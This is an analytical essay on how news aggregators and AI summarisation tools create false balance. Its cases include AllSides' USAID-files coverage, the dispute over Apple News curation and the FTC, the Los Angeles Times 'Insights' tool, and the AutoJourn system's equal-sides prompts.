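Telling readers what two sides claim and why one of them fails is demanding, but a news story can do it in a few sentences. Gerken gives the example of a short CNN story about a study of the MMR vaccine and autism. It mentioned the 1998 paper that started the scare, explained that the paper's author had misrepresented information about the 12 children it was based on, and quoted an expert who counted 17 earlier studies in seven countries, covering hundreds of thousands of children.

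Gerken admits that reporters often lack the expertise, space or commercial incentive to do this, which is why he includes the feasibility clause. An aggregator could rely heavily on that clause, since a small staff could not check the evidence behind every story. But the staff could often easily copy a sentence about the evidence from an article already on the page.

By Gerken's standard, a page of left, centre and right columns can include opposing claims, and it is often good to do so. The fault is that the page doesn't show readers how strong the support for each claim is. However, Gerken wrote his principle for science, where reporters can point to trials, replications and reviews. Much of what aggregators carry is political news, where the evidence may be documents that few people have read in full.

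### The USAID files

On November 25, 2026, the Trump administration published about 250 files from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign-aid agency it had largely shut down the year before. Trump said they showed that billions of dollars "were being wasted to destroy our country". Samantha Power, who ran the agency under Joe Biden, called them "cherry-picked" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Trump takes victory lap after USAID files released*).

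On December 3 AllSides listed two pieces about the USAID Files, each with the outlet's own headline and a short excerpt. AllSides' *USAID Was Funding A Global Progressive Influence Machine* (2026) lists a piece from the website ZeroHedge under "From the Right", with a Lean Right rating. AllSides' *Trump and Musk's 'USAID Files' are another failed attempt* (2026) lists one from the cable news channel MS NOW, rated Left, under "From the Left". AllSides marked both as opinion and linked them to a roundup titled "USAID Files: Alarming Revelations or Right-Wing Conspiracy?"

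The excerpts contradict each other on the facts. ZeroHedge's writer describes efforts to work with technology companies "to silence online dissent" and "crush the alternative media", and adds that the agency's humanitarian projects were probably "merely a cover" for ideological spending. According to the MS NOW piece, conservatives claimed the files proved censorship, but "the documents showed no such thing".

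Some of this can be checked. Griffiths (2026), in *What Is in the USAID Files?*, suggests separating what officials discussed, what outside organisations proposed and what the government actually did. Sorted that way, the claims look quite different from one another:

- **Asking platforms to remove posts.** The agency did this. King (2026), in *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies*, lists emails with Facebook employees about removing content described as threatening a partner organisation in Libya and staff of a programme in Sudan. Whether the posts were threats or dissent is also checkable, by reading them.
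- **Crushing alternative media.** The files include a note in which the Global Disinformation Index, an outside group, proposed to defund, downrank and deplatform "high risk media" in three countries. A proposal is not a programme. The New York Post found no sign in the files that USAID had paid for it, according to Semblen's *Trump administration publishes internal USAID files online* (2026), a page from another aggregator.
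- **Humanitarian work as a cover.** This is a claim about the purpose of a budget of tens of billions of dollars, and 250 selected files can't establish it. Semblen also relays an estimate by the journalist Judd Legum that work on misinformation took about $14 million of a $35 billion budget, or 0.04 percent. That figure counts against the claim, but not decisively, because Trump's complaint also covered diversity programmes and support for left-wing media.
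- **No censorship.** The MS NOW claim depends partly on a definition. If any official request to take down a post is censorship, the Facebook emails are evidence of it. If censorship requires pressure that a company can't refuse, a critic needs evidence of pressure. CBS News reported, again by Semblen's account, that agency lawyers had written that USAID "cannot tell social media and tech companies what to do". That suggests the lawyers knew the limit, not that every official kept to it.

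The rest is the writers' judgement of the facts. No document could refute "radical", "progressive influence machine" or MS NOW's "nothingburgers".

A reader who has only the headlines, excerpts and labels can't make any of these distinctions. The labels "Lean Right" and "Left" don't show that the files contain the requests to Facebook, or that the plan to deplatform outlets came from outside the agency. They also don't identify the writer. The MS NOW author is Nina Jankowicz, according to RealClearPolitics' *'USAID Files' Another Failed Right-Wing Conspiracy* (2026). She briefly led a government board on disinformation in 2022, so she has both relevant experience and a stake in the argument.

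AllSides linked the two opinion pieces to a third, "USAID Planned to Build a Global Speech Police", by the journalist Matt Taibbi, whom it rates Center. Taibbi too has a history with the subject, having helped publish the Twitter Files, an earlier set of internal documents about content moderation. Judging by their headlines, the three pieces, one from each part of the spectrum, contain two accusations and one denial. An even spread of slants doesn't guarantee an even spread of positions on a factual question, let alone a spread that matches the evidence. A reader who expects a centrist to weigh both sides might also take Taibbi's headline as the verdict.

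The roundup's title makes things worse by offering two answers, "alarming revelations" and "right-wing conspiracy." Neither would be a good summary if the files contain real and troubling requests to Facebook but don't reveal a plot to run the world's media.

To its credit, AllSides compared opinion with opinion and labelled it as such, and on November 27 it had posted a roundup of the news itself, whose title mentioned former officials' doubts about selective disclosure. People curate AllSides, and human editors can leave the evidence out as easily as software can if they follow rules that sort by politics.

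Under its count of the outlets that ran the USAID story, Semblen tells readers that the number "shows reach, not whether it is true". The notice discourages readers from treating the count as evidence that the story is true, but it doesn't show which claims are better supported.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies only to questions that evidence can answer, but even Boykoff and Boykoff applied it more widely. Their second measure concerned what to do about global warming. Of the 367 articles that discussed this, 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this balance as bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that governments should act immediately and make action compulsory.

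The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008), which accepts that false balance was a real problem in reporting on climate science, objects that this confuses scientific findings with "the separate question of what ought to be done". The objection is sound, because climate scientists can say how much warming a given policy would prevent, but expertise in physics doesn't settle whether that is worth a higher fuel bill. The answer depends on how people value money, freedom and future generations. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that giving both sides equal weight was a proper check on bias in political and social matters and went wrong only in science.

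The USAID dispute centres on a question of this kind. Some think a government should never ask a company to take down lawful speech. Others think an agency has a duty to protect its local partners and should at least make the request. A page can fairly give these views equal space.

Ongoing factual disputes are harder to judge. CBS News' *USAID documents reveal agency's push to control "disinformation"* (2026) reports that the release exceeds 2,000 pages, and the administration has said more will follow. King noted that it was unclear which proposals the agency had carried out. *FBI interviews former USAID officials about documents newly posted on agency website* (Lucas and Bouscaren, 2026) reported on December 4 that the FBI had interviewed some of the staff named in the files. An editor who announced that week that the overall evidence favoured one side would have risked repeating the mistake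 platforms made with the lab leak.

Even when a dispute is unresolved, some of the facts within it can be settled. Anyone can read the emails to Facebook, so a page that treated their existence as one side's opinion would mislead its readers, however the larger argument turns out.

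## The case that weighting evidence lets the platform pick a political side

To show readers how strong the evidence for each claim is, as Gerken wants, somebody has to judge that evidence. On a large platform, that judge gains a lot of power. When a newspaper misjudges a story, its rivals may print the correction. A feed preinstalled on a phone has less competition, and a score that determines which stories appear in it can keep readers from ever learning that a claim exists.

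Weighting evidence could favor one political side even if the scorers are honest. Suppose a team carefully checks 50 claims about crimes by immigrants and five about shootings by police. Even if every verdict is right, conservative outlets will probably end up with the longer list of errors, because the team checked more claims about the subject those outlets write about most. Politics can also affect which institutions a scorer treats as reliable and how low a score has to be before the platform stops showing a story. Readers see only the resulting number, which looks like a measurement, so they may be less wary of it than of an openly partisan columnist.

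Some companies that rate news outlets are already starting to control which outlets people see. According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard, which rates outlets' reliability, is launching an AI chatbot that draws only on sources NewsGuard has rated as reliable. The chatbot links prominently to the sources it used so that users can check them, but users can't easily see what it left out.

### A consensus declared too early

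A scorer who defers to experts also repeats their mistakes. The best-known recent example is the origin of COVID-19, which experts treated as settled before there was enough evidence.

In February 2020, when outsiders had the new coronavirus's genome but little information about the first patients, 27 scientists published a letter in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The Washington Post reported that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who had raised the possibility of a laboratory origin, was repeating a debunked conspiracy theory. In March, Kristian Andersen and four other scientists argued in Nature Medicine that the genome showed no sign of deliberate engineering, and they had evidence for that. They also wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. That was much harder to support, because a researcher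 could catch a natural virus from a sample, and its genome would look natural. A House subcommittee later published messages showing that some of the five scientists had taken a laboratory escape seriously in February. They say they changed their minds as they studied more evidence.

In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. In May, 18 scientists wrote in Science that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. Later that month, President Biden ordered an intelligence review, Facebook dropped its ban, and the Post corrected its headline. Little new evidence about the virus itself had appeared, and these changes came mostly because people had become more willing to admit how little anyone knew.

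The natural explanation may still be right. In 2022, researchers showed that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live mammals. The CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, but with low confidence. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal source, though the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. So the mistake in 2020 was overconfidence, whichever explanation is correct.

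A scorer who counted expert statements in April 2020 would have given the laboratory theory a score near zero. A scorer who asked what the evidence could rule out might have written "no sign of engineering, and too little data to judge an accident", which would not have needed a retraction. The case is a good argument against treating experts' announcements as evidence in themselves, but a weaker one against describing the evidence. It is also only one case, and people who cite it rarely count the times when an early consensus held up. Still, the theory's best-known supporters were Republicans, so the error disadvantaged one political side, whose members had a fair reason to ask who would do the scoring next time.

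### The Apple News dispute

People have fought over whether Apple News, which tens of millions of people read, takes sides. Apple's editors choose the app's Top Stories, and Apple says that they "vet each story in those groups for quality and accuracy", according to AllSides' *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025). By Apple's own account, its editors already weigh evidence, though the app doesn't show readers any scores.

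The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that campaigns against liberal bias in the media, began publishing counts of Apple News stories in November 2025. Each morning its researchers label the app's top 20 stories with the AllSides slant ratings of their outlets. In January 2026, 440 of 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets and none from right-leaning ones, according to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*. The Washington Post had 72 stories, and the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal had 54 each. The White House accused Apple News, Google and MSN of "solely amplifying leftist news", but that overstates MRC's count, in which 180 stories came from centrist or unaffiliated sources.

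On February 11, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. He cited MRC's work and asked Apple to "take corrective action swiftly" if it was excluding conservative sources, according to CBS News' *FTC warns Apple's Tim Cook over alleged political bias*. Ferguson accepted that the FTC "is not the speech police" and could not make Apple favour any ideology, but he argued that Apple might be misleading its customers. In the passage that the FTC published, he wrote that promoting or suppressing articles for their politics may be illegal if it contradicts a company's terms of service, or if customers reasonably expect otherwise and the company doesn't tell them. He wrote that it may also be illegal if it causes customers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that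 no benefits outweigh.

Gilman (2026), in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, found little to support an FTC case against Apple over its selection of news stories. Apple's terms of service don't promise political neutrality, or even freedom from errors. To show a misleading omission, the FTC would have to establish what readers expected and what Apple should have disclosed. As for injury, Gilman argues that choosing stories is what a news service sells, so the practice isn't unfair just because some customers would prefer different choices. Readers can also avoid the supposed harm fairly easily by opening another app.

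The First Amendment is another obstacle. Gilman cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated large platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. The government can punish fraud, but it can't generally order a private editor to be balanced. Gilman suspects that the letter was either political posturing or an attempt to obtain through pressure what the FTC couldn't legally require.

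Ferguson's theory would be stronger against a company that broke a specific promise. David Bozell, MRC's president, tried to identify one in a second complaint that March. Apple had said that users could block publications, but MRC found that stories from blocked outlets still appeared when Apple's editors selected them, according to NewsBusters' *‘Deceptive Trade’* (2026), an article on MRC's own site. Gilman thinks this kind of gap between words and practice could support a case. But Apple discloses the exception on the same support page that describes its vetting, and a setting in the app lets users see only the publications they follow. Even a successful case might only make Apple explain the feature better, without adding any conservative stories.

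Napoli (2026) makes a different objection.

*Considering the Federal Trade Commission's Double Standard on Media Bias* points out that the FTC used one media watchdog's research against Apple while investigating another, NewsGuard, some of whose findings are critical of conservative outlets. The FTC also approved a merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, mainly on the condition that they not use outside services that assess outlets' journalistic standards. These actions support the worry that scoring news is a form of political power. They also suggest that the government is a poor choice to police that power, because officials can favour the scorers whose results they like.

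Pressure may change what a platform carries even without a legal case. Tani (2026), in *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, reports that Apple let the Daily Mail into its UK service after the paper complained to British regulators. In the US, Apple News had gone 99 days without a right-leaning story in MRC's morning checks, and the first one appeared two days after Ferguson's letter. The timing suggests the letter may have had an effect, but the change was small. Across February, 8 of 530 stories from AllSides-rated outlets came from right-leaning ones, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026).

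MRC published its first full year of data on November 17. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) counted 6,849 stories from AllSides-rated outlets, of which 4,832 (71 percent) came from left-leaning outlets and 81 (about 1 percent) from right-leaning ones. The remaining 1,936 (28 percent) presumably came from centrist outlets. Google News did only slightly better by MRC's standard, with 239 right-leaning stories out of 6,317, or about 4 percent. *MRC Urges FTC To Open Formal Investigation Into Apple News Bias* (Loranger, 2026), which MRC published on December 2, reports that Bozell then wrote to Ferguson again to ask for a second warning to Apple and a formal investigation.

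Apple was also facing complaints from the other direction. It had just included Newsmax, a right-leaning outlet, among the news partners for its Siri AI assistant. Darcy (2026) reported in *Apple's Rotten Source* that the deal outraged news executives.

### How good the counts are

The technology site AppleInsider has objected to MRC's method since February. When MRC renewed its request, AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) blamed MRC's research methods for creating the problem MRC was complaining about. AppleInsider's *FTC uses selective Apple News study to ask Apple to stop promoting* gives the detailed objections, which vary in quality.

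AppleInsider points out that a morning check misses stories featured later in the day, and it found a Fox News story from about 5 p.m. in the app's featured section. MRC could close this gap by checking at random hours. But one story doesn't show that the evening feed is balanced, and MRC told the New York Post, in a report carried by Fox Business, that it had tried different times.

Other critics, including the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, note that the app personalises what each user sees. Weinzierl and Mastrine say this is true of much of the app but not of the Top Stories section. Their count for AllSides, over two weeks in October 2025, found that 54 percent of 82 Top Stories came from the left, 35 percent from the centre and none from the right. When they included the Trending Stories section, the right's share was 2 percent. A similar AllSides count in 2023 found a share of 1 percent.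 These results make it unlikely that MRC simply miscounted, although the AllSides counts relied on the same slant ratings and were also done in the morning.

The shares depend a good deal on how outlets are rated. AllSides puts The Wall Street Journal's news reporting in the centre, but its opinion pages lean right. If MRC had counted all 54 of the Journal's January stories as right-leaning, the right's share would have risen from zero to about 9 percent, and the left would still have had 71 percent.

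AppleInsider's best objection is that MRC looked for outlets, such as Breitbart, that don't publish on Apple News, so its editors couldn't have featured them. MRC's own data help show how much this matters. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) took the 50 most-visited US news sites and removed aggregators and unrated sites, which left 25 left-leaning outlets, eight in the centre and six on the right. The right therefore has 15 percent of the outlets on that list, or 11 percent without Breitbart and the Gateway Pundit, the two that AppleInsider says are missing from the app. The left has about two-thirds. The supply of popular outlets could explain most of the left's 71 percent, but not why the right gets only 1 percent. This comparison is rough because outlets differ in how much they publish. Apple may also be responsible for some of the absences, since it told MRC that it was no longer accepting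 unsolicited applications.

### What an outlet count shows about claims

The counts are good evidence that Apple's editors rarely feature right-leaning outlets in the morning. This affects which publishers get readers and money, and it's a reason to look for missing stories. But MRC's outlet counts can't show which factual claims readers saw, whether those claims were true, or whether the articles included conservative arguments.

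Many of the stories have no obvious political side. In the AllSides study, a CNN article about the Nobel Prize in medicine and a CBS article about a hurricane both count towards the left's share. One of the Fox News stories Apple featured in February was about the rise of colon cancer. If Apple had replaced CNN's Nobel article with an equally accurate one from Fox, the count would have looked more balanced, but readers would have learned the same thing.

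MRC also cites headlines it considers biased, including "Data shows three-quarters of ICE arrestees in Minnesota had no criminal record" from MPR News. This factual claim about people arrested by the federal immigration agency may help one side politically, but MRC doesn't dispute the figure. If the figure is right, leaving it out for balance would make readers less informed. A fair critic could still ask whether the article explained how many of those people faced pending charges, or whether Apple's editors also feature accurate figures that help the other side, but would have to read the articles to find out.

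MRC's more telling count covers the first two weeks of February, when Apple featured 57 headlines about immigration enforcement and the related fight over funding, none of them from a right-leaning outlet. Much of that debate is about values, such as how to weigh border control against the hardship deportation causes, and Apple can't justify leaving out one side's values on grounds of accuracy. Reporters at the outlets it featured may well have quoted conservatives fairly, but Mill thought people should hear a case from those who believe it, and Apple's readers didn't.

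### One threshold or equal shares

Some people want platforms to weigh evidence and others want them to treat left and right equally, but platforms may not be able to do both.

Suppose a feed has 200 stories to choose from, 100 from left-leaning outlets and 100 from right-leaning ones. Each has a factuality rating from 0 to 100, and the platform shows every story that scores at least 70. Sixty stories from the left-leaning outlets pass, but only 30 from the right-leaning ones do. Two-thirds of the feed then comes from left-leaning outlets, although the platform applied the same rule to every story and didn't consider political leaning.

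The platform can get equal shares in two ways, both of which treat stories differently according to their side:

| Rule (invented numbers) | Left stories shown | Right stories shown | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything that scores 70 or more | 60 | 30 | The shares are unequal |
| Lower the threshold to 55 for the right only | 60 | 60 | The feed shows 30 stories that would have failed if they came from the left |
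| Keep 70 for both, but drop half of the left's passing stories | 30 | 30 | The feed hides 30 stories that would have passed if they came from the right |

The last option harms accuracy least, since everything in the feed still meets the standard. An app with only 20 slots has to drop most passing stories anyway, so it could show ten from each side without readers noticing much. But a left-leaning story that passed would have a one-in-six chance of appearing, compared with one in three for a right-leaning story.

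The conflict arises whichever side scores lower, but it disappears if equal numbers from each side pass. It also matters less for opinion pieces. A platform could apply one factuality threshold to news reports and give equal space to the two sides' arguments about values, if it also checks the factual claims in those arguments.

Ferguson's letter does not fit this example well. A company that applied the first rule honestly would produce a lopsided feed without choosing anything for its politics. Counting the outlets in that feed would not show whether politics had guided the company's choices.

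### Biased raters or real differences

Whether the first rule is fair depends on why the right's stories scored lower. The raters may be biased, the right-leaning outlets in the pool may make more errors, or both may be true.

MRC favours the first explanation. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, calls both rating firms "leftist" and treats the overlap between their highly rated outlets and the apps' choices as more evidence of an anti-conservative agenda. But both explanations predict that overlap, because the raters and Apple's editors would like the same outlets whether they shared a political bias or were all good at recognising accurate reporting.

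The number of fact-checks aimed at each side doesn't show whether a fact-checker is biased. ConWebWatch's *A Tale Of Two Fact-Checkers* describes an MRC complaint about Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation that published 296 checks in early 2020, 55 of them on right-leaning users and outlets and 12 on left-leaning ones. ConWebWatch, a persistent critic of MRC, replied that the imbalance doesn't prove bias unless both sides spread the same amount of misinformation. That's correct, but the counts don't prove that the right spreads more misinformation either, because Lead Stories chose what to check.

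A better test would randomly sample, say, 500 factual claims from each side's news reports. Researchers would remove the outlets' names and have people of different politics check the claims against court records, official statistics and other primary documents. If the gap shrank once raters couldn't see the names, reputation had probably been lowering the scores. If conservative raters also found more errors in the conservative outlets' claims, bias against conservatives would be a poor explanation. Agreement between raters isn't proof, however, since people of different politics can share a mistaken assumption.

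Researchers could also plant matching errors, because an article's politics still show when the names are hidden. They might overstate a crime figure by 20 percent in an article that favours the right, understate it by 20 percent in one that favours the left, and see whether raters mark both down equally. Another check would use a full list of past verdicts, since people mainly remember the famous reversals. If raters are too harsh on the right, the claims they called false and later had to reopen, as with the laboratory theory, should come disproportionately from the right.

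Comparing similar outlets would also help. A right-leaning group made up largely of small opinion sites might score worse on accuracy than a left-leaning group full of large newsrooms with fact-checking departments. The difference would be real, but it would reflect money and staff more than conservatism, and it would give a platform no reason to mark down a well-staffed conservative newspaper.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right's average rating is ten points lower and that hiding outlets' names cuts the gap to six. The platform would have good reason to correct for the four points that came from reputation, but not for the other six until somebody showed that they came from bias too. Even a platform that had corrected every bias it could measure might therefore still show more stories from one side.

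## How automated aggregators produce false balance

A company that aims for balance may only want to show readers views they would otherwise miss. To automate that aim, programmers have to translate it into steps a computer can follow, such as "find a contrary view" or "write 50 words for each side". If the resulting page makes unequal claims look equal, the fault may lie in the aim, the programmers' choice of steps, or the way the software carried them out.

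If an aggregator would produce false balance even with software that made no mistakes, a more accurate model won't help, and somebody has to change the instructions.

### The Los Angeles Times and "Insights"

The best-known failure of an automated opposing view involved Insights, a tool the Los Angeles Times launched on March 3, 2025. It gathered outside views, much as an aggregator might, and displayed them under the paper's own columns. In *A letter to readers*, the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, promised "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives".

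Insights covered articles written from a point of view, such as editorials, reviews and commentary, but not news reports. Euronews (2025) reported that a button took readers to the bottom of the page, where they found a slant label, a summary of the column and a list of different views on the topic. Particle, a startup, supplied the labels, which ran from Left to Right in five steps. Perplexity, an AI search company, supplied the software that identified a column's ideas and, according to Futurism, helped generate the replies.

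No editor or journalist reviewed the AI tool's results before publication, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. The LA Times expected reader feedback to make the results more accurate over time, so readers would see the errors first. The journalists' union objected that "unvetted" analysis would erode trust in the news and that the newspaper could have spent the money on reporters, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view*.

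Insights carried a notice that it "makes no judgment on the quality of any piece of journalism" or the viewpoint behind it. The notice was candid, but it meant readers would get contrary views with no indication of how good they were.

The trouble began within a day. On February 25, the columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about the centenary of Anaheim's removal of four council members affiliated with the Ku Klux Klan, presenting it as a lesson in fighting tyranny. Insights added several bullet points as "different views", and one became notorious. It reported that "local historical accounts" sometimes explained the Klan of the 1920s as white Protestants' reaction to a changing society, not as a movement driven openly by hate, and it ended with the words "minimizing its ideological threat".

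According to another bullet, some critics thought that dwelling on the Klan's past influence "distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city", and some residents considered recent Klan rallies isolated incidents. Futurism paraphrased a third bullet as saying that some people in the region saw no "formal proof" that the Klan was all that bad.

Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, noticed the bullets on March 4 and posted screenshots. Within hours the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from Arellano's column but left it on others. A CNN report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 964* found that Soon-Shiong did not know about the bullets until hours after they appeared.

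### Whether the tool defended the Klan

Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, told staff that April that the notorious sentence "did not defend the KKK". He thought people had misread it because of its backwards phrasing, and he was angry at other outlets for reporting that AI had defended the Klan, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Arellano largely agreed. In a March 7 column he pointed out that news reports had dropped the sentence's last four words, which describe the local accounts as minimising the threat. He argued that the tool had only noted a local habit of playing down the Klan, which was the point of his column, according to UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. He added that readers who disliked the tool could ignore it, as they could the comments section.

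The defence is right about the sentence, which reports a real tradition and even criticises it, but it doesn't explain the sentence's placement. If a columnist argues that a city has forgotten how bad the Klan was, and a tool adds that local accounts play the Klan down, the tool's example supports him. Insights presented the example as a reply to him, so readers who expected a disagreement under that heading understandably read it as one.

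This was partly an error of execution, because the software misread the column when it listed the bullet as a different view. Without that error, it would still have needed a different view to list, and there is no well-supported case that the Klan was not a hateful movement. Soon-Shiong wrote in his letter that Insights would appear on only "some" opinion pieces, but he did not say what the tool should do when it found no credible objection.

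Futurism's objection that the bullets gave the Klan's apologists publicity "with no rebuttal" is only partly right, because the column above them was a long rebuttal. But readers who used the button to jump to the bottom saw only an AI-written summary of that rebuttal.

Arellano had a more serious criticism of how the tool used its sources in the other two notes, which he called "wildly out of context". A citation shows readers where a view came from, but not whether the view is relevant to the column or the source is reliable. "Local historical accounts" could mean academic histories or pamphlets by people promoting the city, which a careful reader would weigh very differently.

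The same design worked better on a column that was mostly about values. Matt Lewis, who describes himself as a Reagan Republican, had argued that callousness was central to Donald Trump's second administration. Insights added the counterpoint that supporters saw limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions as closing loopholes and protecting American workers. Lewis told the AP that he liked the tool and that its counterpoints were "very fair" (Click2Houston, *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*). Whether the limits protect workers is partly a factual question, but much of the disagreement is about what a country owes to migrants.

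Lewis was amused that the tool had labelled his column "center-left", presumably because it criticised Trump. Particle's labels at least depended on the article, unlike labels an aggregator copies from the publisher. But software can easily misjudge a writer's overall politics from their opinion of one politician. Benton (2025) argued in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that labelling an opinion piece also makes it harder for readers to change their minds.

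Becerra said in April 2025 that the paper had "moved on" from a separate "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted, which never launched. Insights stayed in use on opinion pieces, and the paper seems to have withdrawn one bad result but kept the tool's design. The tool's page, Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights*, was still online in 2026 with the same notice about making no judgment. The paper does not appear to have announced that it closed the tool, but it is unclear how often new columns still carry it.

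An editor would probably have caught the bullet point about the Klan in seconds. According to the newsletter The Present Age, that kind of human check is the most basic rule for using AI in journalism. An aggregator that handles thousands of stories a day can't have an editor check every one, so it depends more on the steps its programmers chose.

### Grouping and counting articles

Software usually groups articles into one story when they appeared at about the same time and use similar words. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, built a collection of news stories this way, grouping articles with similar vocabularies published within three days of each other. They gave more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, then checked the groups by hand.

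This works well for finding coverage of one event but badly for finding out who agrees with whom. Take the sentences "the vaccine causes autism" and "the vaccine never causes autism". Cosine similarity, a standard measure, compares texts by the words they share. If every word counts equally and none repeats, it is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths:

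4 ÷ √(4 × 5) ≈ 0.89

A score of 1 would mean the sentences used exactly the same words. By this measure the two are nearly identical, although one denies the other.

A group made this way has a topic but no record of who claimed what, so the software may present two articles as opposing sides when they answer different questions. After David Helvarg wrote in the Los Angeles Times about possible cuts to the federal ocean and weather agency, Insights offered the reply that Trump's supporters saw the cuts as part of shrinking government. If a column warned that the cuts would make storm forecasts worse, this reason for wanting them would leave the warning unanswered, but a reader could easily think the two sides disagreed about forecasts. Sorting by claim would separate the two questions and show that nobody had contradicted the warning.

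Software can also miscount support when outlets republish each other's work. Editor and Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage* (2026) explains that a pattern can seem more widespread than it really is when several newspapers run the same article. If Ground News counted the 38 reposts of the first report in its Florida vaccine item, that report accounted for 39 of the item's 340 articles. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many newsrooms had confirmed the story.

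Removing copies solves only part of this problem. Ten reporters may each write an original article about the same press release, and software that looks for matching text will count ten sources although all ten rely on one. This overcounting can make a weak claim look as widely supported as a strong one, or make a slightly stronger claim look overwhelmingly supported.

### Slots that software has to fill

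AutoJourn, a demonstration system released in July 2026 that turns online discussions into news articles, shows how programmers can require a system to produce disagreement. A user picks a Reddit thread, and the system identifies its main topics. The language model GPT-4o then writes reasons for agreeing and disagreeing. The system summarises each side, merges the summaries and expands the result into an article.

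*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes the output of the second step as a list with the same number of reasons on each side. In a version that gives the model supporting documents, the prompt requires at least six opinions, each marked "Agree" or "Disagree", and supplies a template with both labels. The prompt has no instruction for cases where one side has no credible reasons.

Suppose the statement is that seawater is salty. A model that has to fill the "Disagree" slot might write that the water in some bays is nearly fresh, which is true but doesn't contradict the statement. The Klan bullet was likewise accurate and on topic but didn't oppose the column. A less careful model might invent an objection instead. Either way, the page shows two sides, and readers can't tell from the layout that one exists only because the template required it. A system allowed to abstain, by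 leaving the slot empty or reporting that it had found no adequately supported objection, wouldn't have this problem.

The way researchers score such systems can make false balance worse. Ghosh and colleagues judged the reasons by "semantic diversity". Software converts each reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between the lists. Six reasons that differ widely therefore score higher than six that overlap, whether or not any are true. On two datasets, the model scored 0.4655 and 0.4775 without supporting documents, and 0.4410 and 0.4484 with them. The team used the version without documents in its public demonstration because it scored higher. The documents wouldn't have guaranteed accuracy, since the system retrieved them for relevance and not reliability.

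Diversity is a sensible goal for moral questions, such as whether to lend money to a friend, because a list of very different reasons would help a reader think. One of the datasets consists of everyday social norms, and the other comes from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. It is a mistake to use the same score for questions that evidence can settle.

### Equal space and missing evidence

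AutoJourn's prompt for merging its two summaries includes the instruction "Ensure both perspectives are equally represented." It also requires neutral language and evidence from both summaries. An earlier system that AutoJourn builds on used a merging prompt that required both positive and negative claims, but not equal representation. The equality requirement was therefore a choice, and was not needed to include a minority view.

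"Equally represented" could mean that the model should describe each side with equal care, but the simplest way for a model to satisfy the instruction is to write about the same amount on each. If the thread is about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, a model that does this will give both answers the same prominence in the merged summary, each with a piece of evidence. AutoJourn then expands the summary into a full article. The reader gets false balance even though no step went wrong, so the fault is clearly in the instructions.

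Attributing claims to people often removes the remaining signs of unequal support. A short summary of the CNN story that Gerken used as an example might read, "Experts say there is no link, while critics argue that there is." Each half is accurate, but "say" and "argue" can describe a claim backed by 17 studies or by none, and the summary omits the facts that distinguished the two. The bullets under Arellano's column used the same formula, with "critics argue" in one place and "some residents claiming" in another.

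AutoJourn has a further step that might remove such information. A classifier flags sentences as biased, and a second model rewrites them in neutral language. Many of the changes look harmless, such as replacing "serves as a poignant example of" with "illustrates". But another shortens "contentious dynamics" to "dynamics", which deletes the information that people disagree. A model that learned to delete emotionally charged words could also delete "debunked", "baseless" and "discredited", even when they accurately describe how weak a claim is.

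The evaluation would probably not catch the loss of a crucial word such as "discredited". Ghosh and colleagues report that rewriting reduced the classifier's bias scores by 82 to 92 percent, while the text stayed about 96 percent similar to neutral reference sentences. On their similarity measure, a 20-word sentence that lost "discredited" would still score about 97 percent.

Their paper sensibly cautions against using the system for important editorial work without human oversight. But an editor who sees only the merged summary has to find the evidence that the earlier steps removed.

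### How researchers score a fair summary

AutoJourn is a demonstration, and a news company could write a better prompt. But the company would need a measure to tell whether the new prompt was better, and the available measures also reward parity between political sides.

In April 2026, Huang and colleagues published one of the most thorough evaluations. They assembled 742 articles about 181 events, usually three or four per event. They included only events covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher, according to AllSides' ratings, so the collection can't show how a model behaves when a side is missing.

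Thirteen models then summarised the articles, in sizes from one billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All came from the open Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The team scored the summaries on five measures:

- **Neutralisation** is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
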